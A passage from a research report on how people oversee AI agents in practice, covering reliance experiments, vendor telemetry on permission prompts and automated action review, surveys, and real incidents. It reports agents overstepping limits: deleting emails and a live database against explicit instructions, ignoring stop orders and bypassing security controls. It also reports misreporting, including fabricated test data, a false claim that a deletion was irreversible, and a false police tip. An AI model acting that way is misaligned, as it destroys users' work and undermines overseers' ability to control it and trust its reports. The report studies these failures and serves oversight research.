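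These results suggest how such an aid might fail in a new setting. Suppose a user who sees only predictions follows 90% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones, and a confidence score changes the odds of following a prediction as it did in the experiment. In the old setting, 20 of 100 predictions are wrong, and the score provides a warning for half of them. In the new setting, 40 are wrong, and the score provides a warning for only eight.

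| Setting and display | Wrong predictions followed | Right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Old, prediction only | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| Old, with confidence score | 15.4 | 4.1 |
| New, prediction only | 30.0 | 6.0 |
| New, with confidence score | 33.8 | 3.1 |

The score reduces total mistakes from 23 to about 19.5 in the old setting. In the new setting, it raises the total slightly, from 36 to about 37, and more of the mistakes are cases of overreliance. The user still finds the score reassuring because it leads them to reject fewer correct predictions.

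Even in the original setting, the second model correctly predicted whether the first would make a mistake only 66% of the time. It also learned only from census data. If the first model made mistakes for a new reason, such as a change in local wages, its accuracy on seemingly similar people in the old data would not help predict those mistakes.

### Teaching people the weak spots in advance

Users could instead learn the limits before they start. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, propose telling people how a system performs on particular groups of cases. For a mailbox, such a description might state that the agent files newsletters well but often misses deadlines in attachments. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, have people work through selected examples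 and help them draw general lessons about when to rely on the AI. Both approaches aim to improve the resolution of people's trust, meaning how closely it follows differences in the system's performance. If the lesson is correct, it should reduce overreliance where the system is weak and underreliance elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues tested interactive explanations, which let participants change the details of a case and see how the prediction changed. Participants found the AI's help more useful, but their decisions didn't improve. In the criminal cases, they were more likely to fixate on age and race and less likely to identify the features that influenced the model's predictions. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. Interactive explanations can leave people with a clear but wrong idea of how a system works.

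Practice with an AI may also improve people's own estimates, even if the AI is poorly calibrated. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people estimated the chance that a cell was a blast, an immature blood cell. Their estimates were too low at first. By the third phase, this bias had fallen by 0.161 on the study's scale among people who saw the AI's original confidence scores, and by 0.084 among those who saw recalibrated ones. The first group started with a larger bias, and both ended close to zero. The study measured how people judged cells, so this result doesn't show that they learned when the AI would be wrong.

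A list of an agent's weak spots is easy to remember, which becomes a problem once the list is out of date. An update can weaken an agent at something it used to do well. When Ishmam and Marino trained models on version 6 of their websites and then on version 1, the models got worse at version 6. A user who had learned the earlier model's strengths would then rely too much on the updated one, even in the same setting. After a move to a new setting, the list may be wrong in both directions. The agent may now read attachments well because the new office has better software, but mishandle newsletters, which it used to file perfectly, because the new office's newsletters contain deadlines.

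### Making people think before they accept

Some aids are meant to change how people judge results rather than tell them what the system can do. One method is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice. All of Fregosi and colleagues' participants solved puzzles this way, and they still sometimes switched from a right answer to a wrong AI answer labeled high-confidence. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether answering first reduced overreliance. The method may also increase underreliance. In a pilot study, people solved only about 26% of such puzzles alone, so most participants probably began with a wrong answer, which they may have been reluctant to give up.

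*To Err Is AI!* (2024) proposes another exercise, debugging an AI system, to build the habit of evaluating AI critically, because a system's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on different data. In principle, this habit should carry over to a new setting better than a list of weak spots or a score, because it doesn't depend on the agent's past record.

It depends on the user's knowledge, which may not carry over to the new setting either. Someone who has just joined a law office can decide which messages look urgent before seeing the agent's choices, but may mistake the same court circular for a newsletter. The user would then agree with the agent and, by the rule of thumb that Lu and Yin observed, trust it more.

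## How people supervise agents in daily use, from product records

Nearly all the experiments lasted a single session and used tasks that researchers chose, so they can't show how people supervise an agent on their own work after months of use. Companies that run agents have records of such use, and a few have published figures from those records. Most of these figures are about coding agents and come from the companies that sell them.

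### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Some of its figures count sessions and others count turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

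| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

With full automatic approval, the agent runs without asking the user to approve anything. If interruptions are independent from turn to turn, the chance that a user interrupts the agent at least once in a four-turn session is about 19% for a new user and 31% for an experienced one.

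Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, users can stop using permission prompts and still supervise the agent, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

Stepping in works only if the user sees the problem in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and an agent can delete a folder in less time than that.

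Many interruptions also have causes other than errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). A higher interruption rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users catch more mistakes.

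### Whether experience explains the change

The rise in automatic approval may reflect settings more than trust, as Anthropic acknowledges. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so people who never wanted prompts still got them until they changed the setting.

The mix of users also changes along the curve. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the analysis five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been different from the start.

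An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve the agent's actions automatically, the other 80 never do, and nobody changes their habits. If 15 of the 20 keep using the agent but only 20 of the 80 do, the share of users who approve automatically rises from 20% to 43%.

Longer turns could explain the rise in interruptions. Anthropic's later study found that each prompt led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If users interrupted after 1% of actions, they would interrupt 4.9% of 5-action turns and 11.4% of 12-action turns, so the rate per turn would more than double without anyone watching more closely. Expertise at a task isn't the same as long experience with Claude Code, but Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they take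 on harder work.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Either better agents or less attentive users could explain these changes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, count interruptions per action and randomly assign the default setting.

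### What independent records add

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from public software projects whose developers had chosen to log their work. About 69% came from Claude Code and the rest from other companies' agents. The researchers measured interruptions only in the Claude Code sessions so they could compare the results with Anthropic's study.

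Users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that the agent asked questions more often than users interrupted it. The researchers don't explain the difference, but their users were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of all sessions came from the toolmaker's own project.

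People objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it during a turn. Most of their visible supervision was, in this report's terms, checking rather than monitoring.

This rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code, so people who delegate the coding don't simply accept the result. But code from those sessions introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the user and agent wrote the code together. Users may object mostly to problems they can see, and security weaknesses often cause no visible failure. The projects also differed, and an automated scanner found the weaknesses, so this comparison can't show that less careful supervision caused the difference.

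Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions with several agents. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*. An AI model identified 16,118 cases in which a user objected because the agent had departed from their instructions or intentions. In 38% of these cases the agent had broken an explicit constraint, and in 23% it had misreported its own work.

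Only 9.3% of the study's cases, about 1,500, had a visible resolution, and 91% of those resolutions required an explicit correction from the user. The study counted a problem only if the user objected to it, so it can't show how many problems users missed, or how many they fixed by editing the code without telling the agent.

### Approvals and standing permissions

By mid-2026, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%. Anthropic thinks the 97% rate suggests that many people approve by reflex, but the rate alone can't show this. Here are two invented users who each see 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful.

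| User | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Inattentive | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% |

An automated reviewer that examines every request can have an even higher approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI uses for Codex. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user. The reviewer approved 713 of them, or 99%. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence of inattention than a high approval rate, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts.

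Users' settings are more direct evidence that many people have stopped reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. About 62% of users had at some point worked with the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (text commands that control a computer).

Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking for approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a script can delete files or send data elsewhere. Nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one if these are percentages of all active command-line users, but only about half did if they are percentages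 of users with rules.

Other companies describe the same habits but give fewer numbers. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another Codex agent without approval prompts. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* reports overly broad permissions among users of its code editor. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland say in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor's users inspect prompts less carefully as approvals accumulate, especially when they run several agents at once.

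Three competitors noticed similar behaviour, so it probably isn't specific to Claude Code. But all three were introducing features that reduce the number of prompts, so they had a reason to emphasise how badly prompts work.

### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, perhaps because they pay more attention to what the agent is going to do than to how it does it. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions fits this pattern. A model attributed about 70% of planning decisions to the user, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

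Plans are also easier to judge than permission prompts. A plan usually arrives before the work begins and describes a goal the user knows well, while a permission prompt interrupts the work and may show a command the user doesn't understand. Users lose little by refusing a plan, but refusing a command can leave a job half done.

Baumann and colleagues found a similar concentration of attention. The step in which Claude Code presents a finished plan made up 0.1% of the agents' actions but was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. This may not independently confirm the pattern, because some of these interruptions may be rejected plans. The agent also waits for the user at this point, while many other actions finish before anyone could stop them.

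Someone may reject a good plan to add a detail, so a 39% rejection rate doesn't mean that 39% of plans were bad. Users may also have missed bad plans. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, participants trusted flawed plans about as often as correct ones.

A sound plan can also lead to a harmful action. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent searched for matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan that said "delete old branches" would have looked fine. To catch the problem, the user would have had to check the command itself, where people seem to pay the least attention.

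### The comparison of flagged sessions

Of these records, Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closest to measuring outcomes. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm from 0, for a reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

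The two percentages cover harm at level 7 or above, but manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested. All the sessions came from accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data.

Users chose their own mode, so this wasn't an experiment. Anthropic did not report adjusting for differences in their projects, skill or backups.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also create a gap where none exists. In this invented example, both modes are equally safe.

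| | Manual approval | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unintended harm | 12 | 12 |
| Flagged sessions, including all 12 | 190 | 500 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The safety systems could flag more harmless sessions in automatic mode if, for example, those sessions were longer. They could equally flag fewer, and then the check's advantage would be larger than it appears. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions were flagged or what share of all sessions they were.

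The grading adds more uncertainty. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question requires one, and that its summaries sometimes "assume the worst". The warning concerns a different research tool, but a model grading harm could make similar mistakes. If the grader wrongly reported serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions in both modes, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, an even larger relative difference. The comparison would be misleading if the grader made more such mistakes in one mode than the other.

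It is also unclear what counts as unrequested harm under manual approval. If a user approved a harmful command just before it ran, the grader has to decide whether that approval was an explicit request or a careless click. In other sessions, the user may never have seen the command because a standing rule allowed it. The automatic mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so part of its advantage may come from that and not from judging commands better than a person does.

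An earlier test used actual actions by Anthropic's employees. The check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. It let through 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had overstepped (95% interval about 9% to 30%). Anthropic concluded that the check was a substantial improvement for people who had switched prompts off, but arguably worse for those who reviewed every action carefully.

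### What logs cannot show

A log records that a user clicked "approve", but not whether they read or understood the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given enough information, so at least six involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but even a user who reads it carefully can't tell from it what the script will do.

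Logs also don't show whether an interruption was right, because nobody knows what the agent would have done next. In one session that Baumann and colleagues describe, a user asked for a change to a project's introductory text, and the agent began installing software. The user stopped it and repeated the request, which seems justified. But when the researchers read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the most common problems was that the user had interrupted before the agent could produce anything useful, and some of those agents may have been about to succeed.

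Some failures never enter the records. *SWE-chat* captures a session only if the developer saves some work to the project afterward, so it misses many sessions in which the user gave up. The average success rating for recorded sessions was 73 out of 100. If another 20% of sessions had ended in complete failure without being logged, the true average would be about 59.

The biggest gap concerns people who use agents outside software. In February, Anthropic also analysed 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, but about half were still in software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all the actions, ranging from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. The involvement figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded a person as involved when none was, and they don't show what the person did.

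Anthropic's later study of Claude Code does include people outside software-related jobs. They achieved a result backed by firm evidence in about 26% of sessions, compared with 30% for people in software-related jobs. The rate varied more with knowledge of the task, from 15% for novices to between 28% and 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. But a model judged both knowledge and success from the same transcripts, and it judged knowledge partly by how users checked and corrected the agent. The firm evidence was often a passed test or saved code, which tasks such as sorting a mailbox don't produce.

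OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of individual Codex users who aren't developers rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. It gives figures on how long their tasks would take a person, but none on how often they approve, interrupt or check the agent's work.

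## Interviews, surveys and user reports

Product records show which buttons users pressed, but not what they thought the agent was doing. To find that out, researchers can ask them. But users can report only what they noticed and remember, so their answers are better evidence of how people think about agents than of how often agents go wrong.

### What first-time users expected

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, compared what companies promise with what newcomers experience. They reviewed the marketing of 102 products sold as AI agents and found three broad uses: operating other software, creating things such as slides or websites, and providing research and advice.

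They then watched 31 people use two agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, in one-hour video sessions. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. Each did two 20-minute tasks while thinking aloud. The possible tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

Participants generally completed the tasks, and their average usability ratings ranged from 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task. But the researchers chose simple tasks that they knew the agents could do, so these results are weak evidence of how users would fare with tasks they chose themselves.

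Participants both underestimated and overestimated the agents. One thought they would have to supply the material for the slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. Another expected Operator to make slides without outside software. When it asked them to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, they complained, "You're throwing the job back at me," because they thought they had to make the slides themselves.

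Shome and colleagues grouped the difficulties into five barriers.

| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Agents don't work as users expect | A user gives only the first step, and the agent treats it as the whole task |
| Agents require trust they haven't earned | A user doesn't want to hand over a Google login |
| Agents don't adapt to how people like to work | A user who knows little about bats gets slides with almost nothing but photographs |
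| Communication takes too much effort | Logs bury the important steps, and users struggle to put their flight preferences into words |
| Agents don't recognise their own limits | Manus recommends courses that don't exist |

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical error, such as a website that blocked automated visitors. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many users didn't realise that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. The researchers saw these failures because they were watching, and would probably have missed many of them if they had only sent participants a questionnaire afterward.

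The study had no comparison group that used a chatbot or worked by hand, and all the participants were from the United States. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT Agent, and newer models have replaced the ones that participants used, so specific faults may have been fixed. The mistaken expectations may last longer, because newcomers still can't learn much about what an agent can do from an empty text box.

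### What the public believes

Few people have used AI agents. In a representative survey of 2,021 American adults in March, Ipsos (2026) found that 9% of those who had used AI in the past week had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. That is about 4.5% of all adults. The true figure may be higher, because Ipsos put the question only to people who had used AI that week, and some people may use an agent without recognising it as one.

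There seems to be no sound representative survey of what the public believes agents can do, at least in the United States. Pollsters tend to ask about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, covers AI's expected effects on 13 areas of life, from jobs to children's safety, but has no question about agents.

Surveys that do mention agents may not measure whether people expect them to make mistakes. Ipsos' *How Americans feel about AI shopping agents* reports that most Americans want the final say over purchases and would limit agents to small purchases or approved brands. They may expect the agent to make mistakes, or they may want to choose how to spend their money.

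People's opinion of their own understanding of AI is a poor guide to what they know. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, who judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of AI, but they got only 49% of the statements right on average, compared with 48% for all respondents. The sample was weighted to match the population but not randomly selected, and the statements weren't specifically about agents. To measure calibration, researchers would have to ask people how likely an agent is to complete particular tasks and compare their answers with the agent's test results.

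### How developers say they supervise agents

Experienced users know more about agents, but they don't necessarily watch them closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience.

The developers described four forms of supervision, two of which take place before the agent starts work. The first is control in advance, such as writing standing instructions or listing files the agent must never delete. Some developers put a lot of time into this, while others kept the default settings.

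The second is joint planning. Developers drafted a plan with the agent, divided the job into small pieces, and sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves. They found it hard to know how much detail to give. One developer felt they had to specify the programming language even when it was obvious, and several had seen agents overlook unstated requirements.

Developers rarely monitored the agent in real time. Most never deliberately read its reasoning as it worked, and those who looked usually skimmed. Developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing things they hadn't asked for. Correcting an agent midway often failed, so another developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

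The developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of supervision. How carefully they checked depended on the work. One developer read every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Developers found code they hadn't written slower to read, and after each correction they felt they had to reread all of it in case the agent had changed something else.

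These accounts fit the product records, in which users objected to finished work far more often than they interrupted it. But the researchers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the answers fall into these four forms. Twelve of the developers also worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own company. Most gave agents small, quick tasks that needed little monitoring, so the results may not apply to agents that run for hours.

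### The shortcuts they take

Because checking takes so long, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- If the plan looked good, they assumed that the agent had followed it.
- If the code passed its tests, they assumed that it was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, changed files or diagrams for anything odd.
- When they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent.

The researchers see these as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could check in full, and some are reasonable in the right conditions. Passed tests are good evidence if the tests cover what the user needs. One developer argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then ignore the code. But in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, code with silent defects passed the compulsory check just as easily as correct code.

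The last shortcut is the most worrying in a new setting, because it leads users to trust the agent most where they are least able to check it. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," they said. A careful reader who doesn't know the language can still miss mistakes that an experienced Go programmer would see.

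Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. For example, if two agents are each wrong on 20% of tasks, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers always match, about 6% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If half of each agent's errors instead have a shared cause, such as an ambiguous prompt, about 14% are wrong.

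### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues looked for a wider range of problems in 163,487 Reddit posts from eight communities that discuss AI agents, many of them focused on coding. They read a sample and listed ways an agent's behavior can differ from what its user expected. A language model suggested additions, which the researchers reviewed, until it found no new kinds. A model then searched all the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them.

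The final classification has 23 kinds of failure in seven groups. The percentages are shares of all the failures found.

| Group | Share | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), using too many resources (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed or expected course (11.5%), planning badly (1.8%), failing to adapt to changes (0.5%) |
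| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreporting its actions (10.3%), the state of the files or systems it works in (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Acting outside the task (7.5%), taking a serious action without asking (4.2%), bypassing security controls (1.3%), asking needlessly (1.2%), acting outside its role (0.8%), misusing sub-agents (0.6%) |
| Social conduct | 6.8% | Unjustified confidence (3.6%), giving in to the user despite the evidence (1.4%), excessive flattery or apology (1.3%), overrating its own work (0.5%) |
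| Exposing information | 2.5% | A single kind |
| Meeting the measure but not the goal | 1.9% | A single kind |

The five most common kinds of failure account for 59% of all failures. In one case, an agent that kept running without making progress apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. More than a tenth of the complaints are about agents departing from the expected course, so developers can't safely assume that an agent has followed a plan just because they approved it.

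The share of complaints about instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months of posts, while the share about stopping and resources rose. Agents may have become better at following instructions, but the first share could also have fallen because other complaints became more common.

People are more likely to post about unusual or infuriating events than routine ones, so these proportions don't show how common each failure is. The model that searched the posts was also set to avoid false alarms, and it missed about a third of the failures in a test against human judgements.

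### Severity, noticeability and experience

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026 to find out how common the failures were. Each user read short scenarios showing five of the 23 kinds of failure. For each failure, they said whether it had happened to them, then rated how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again afterward. Each kind received 14 to 17 ratings.

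Participants had experienced the failure in 187 of the 365 ratings. They had most often experienced failures of social conduct. Of 17 people asked, 15 had seen an agent give in to them despite the evidence, though this kind of failure made up only 1.4% of the Reddit complaints. Only one of 14 people asked had known an agent to expose information. Across the 23 kinds of failure, how often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

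The failures that participants considered most serious tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice. Spearman's rho between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings and 1 means identical ones. Participants rated bypassing security controls and taking serious actions without asking as both severe and hard to notice. Users might never learn that an agent had switched off a security check, whereas they would see flattery in its reply.

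These are participants' opinions about how noticeable the failures are, not measurements of how often people notice them. Participants may also have judged some failures to be serious because they would be hard to notice, since hidden damage can continue for longer. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that the most harmful failures are the hardest to notice, though participants expected this.

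People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who hadn't, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to deal with it. But people can report a failure only if they noticed it, so those who reported one had mostly seen cases that were easy to notice. Mittal and colleagues also recruited frequent users, which leaves out anyone who gave up on agents after a serious failure.

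Changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term remedy, making up 36% of those described by participants who had experienced a failure. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. Yang and colleagues' tests showed that better instructions can help a great deal, but unlike restricted permissions, they don't prevent an agent from acting. The second most common complaint on Reddit was that an agent had broken an explicit instruction.

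### What people remember without help

Before showing any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked participants to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of a type the researchers were studying, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types. After seeing the scenarios, participants between them reported having experienced all 23. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery or apology at first, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it said they had experienced it.

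Across the 23 kinds of failure, how often people mentioned a kind unprompted had almost no correlation with how many said they had experienced it when shown a scenario (rho = −0.06). With only 23 kinds, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.36, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

The researchers attribute the gap to the limits of memory, but the questions also differed. The opening question asked for one example, so someone who had experienced ten kinds of failure would still have named one, probably the most annoying. In the scenarios, the researchers asked whether each kind had ever happened. Even so, the result is a good reason not to estimate how common failures are from the stories users tell first. Researchers can get a fuller account by describing each kind of failure and asking about it separately.

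### Failures that nobody reports

Scenarios help people remember only the failures they noticed at the time. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a representative survey of 1,106 workers, respondents said they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. The survey covered AI in general. Respondents may have edited little because most of the work was good or because they missed its faults, and Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing doesn't directly measure quality.

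A user who keeps an honest record has the same problem. If an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right and the user catches 39% of the errors, as participants did with silent defects in the coding experiment, the user will notice about eight of the 20 errors and record 92 successes. Even if they forget nothing, they will overestimate the agent's success rate by 12 percentage points.

Unnoticed errors can even make the worse of two agents look better. In this invented example, a user gives each agent 100 tasks.

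| | Agent with obvious errors | Agent with plausible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 80 | 70 |
| Errors | 20 | 30 |
| Errors the user notices | 16 | 6 |
| Successes in the user's record | 84 | 94 |

The second agent would also get fewer complaints and better reviews. Asking users how confident they are wouldn't reveal the problem, because people in the coding experiment were nearly as confident about the defects they missed as about those they fixed.

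Mittal and colleagues suggest adding a simple way for users to flag unexpected behaviour as it happens. This would record failures before people forget them, but users would still flag only what they noticed. To count the failures users miss, someone has to check independently, for example by comparing a random sample of finished work with the original files.

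## Incidents in which agents went wrong in real settings

Survey answers usually describe each failure in only a line or two. A few incidents are better documented because the people involved posted screenshots or kept logs of what the agent did. Some of these records are detailed enough to reconstruct what the user knew, when they noticed the problem and whether they could still stop it.

### Summer Yue's mailbox

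In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for her answer.

Yue had some reason to trust the agent. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it the same job on her main inbox, which held far more mail, including messages she cared about.

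Yue noticed while the agent was still deleting. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it by instant message to stop, to no effect. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post. She had to run to the computer the agent was working on and stop it there.

Several reports also give a cause, which is Yue's own inference. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* links the failure to "compaction", and Dataconomy reports that the large inbox triggered a process that removed Yue's safety instruction. Both present this inference as fact. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software compacts a long history by replacing the earlier parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model continues without it.

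This explanation would account for the weeks of good behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compaction starts at 150,000 words and the average email has 200. A test inbox of 100 emails has 20,000 words, too few to trigger compaction, while a large inbox triggers it after 750 emails. By the 3/n rule, 300 clean runs on the test inbox would put the failure rate there below about 1%, but they would not test what happens after the 750th email. The guidance software reused in the Ariane 5 rocket failed in a similar way.

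Compaction doesn't explain as easily why the agent kept going after Yue's new messages. The software may have held them back until the agent finished a batch of deletions, or the model may have received them and carried on. A message telling an agent to stop works only if the model receives and follows it, whereas shutting down the program doesn't depend on the model.

The original instruction to wait relied on the model to hold itself back, whereas a permission prompt comes from the surrounding software and can block an action even when the model has lost the instruction. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but if compaction was the cause, an apology would not prevent a repeat.

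### The deleted Replit database

Unlike Yue's agent, which had a good record before it failed, the one Jason Lemkin used had a bad record. Lemkin, who founded the business software community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with the agent on Replit, a programming platform. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post in which he complains of the agent "constantly ignoring code freezes", which are orders to make no changes.

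The agent deleted the app's live database during a freeze (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). Lemkin had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025).

The agent had worked on the same project for more than a week, so the setting was not new to it. The freeze only withdrew its permission to alter anything, and it still had the access to do so. It had broken earlier freezes, which was the warning sign. Lemkin's post suggests that he saw these lapses as an annoyance in an otherwise productive experiment, and an unwanted edit to a page is usually no more than that. But an agent that ignores a freeze when the damage is small may also do so when it could cause serious harm.

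An article reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and later came back to find the data gone, so he had no chance to step in. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and data, which a user would look at to check whether the app still worked. The evidence doesn't establish that the agent intended to hide the loss, although some reports call this a cover-up. Agents also invent data when they can't find any, as they did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

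The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone. The Stack observes that he seemed to believe it, although Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also covered database changes. Replit did recover the data. In the decision model's terms, restoring the data was a much smaller burden than losing it, but a user who relied on the agent's answer would not have tried to restore it.

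The agent's account of its motives deserves similar caution. In the screenshots Lemkin shared, it called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". A language model asked why something went wrong will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

### Claude on real websites

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The model was taking part in a test, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page belonged to a police website that collects tips from the public. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Prokerala's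 *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it left the name and contact fields blank.

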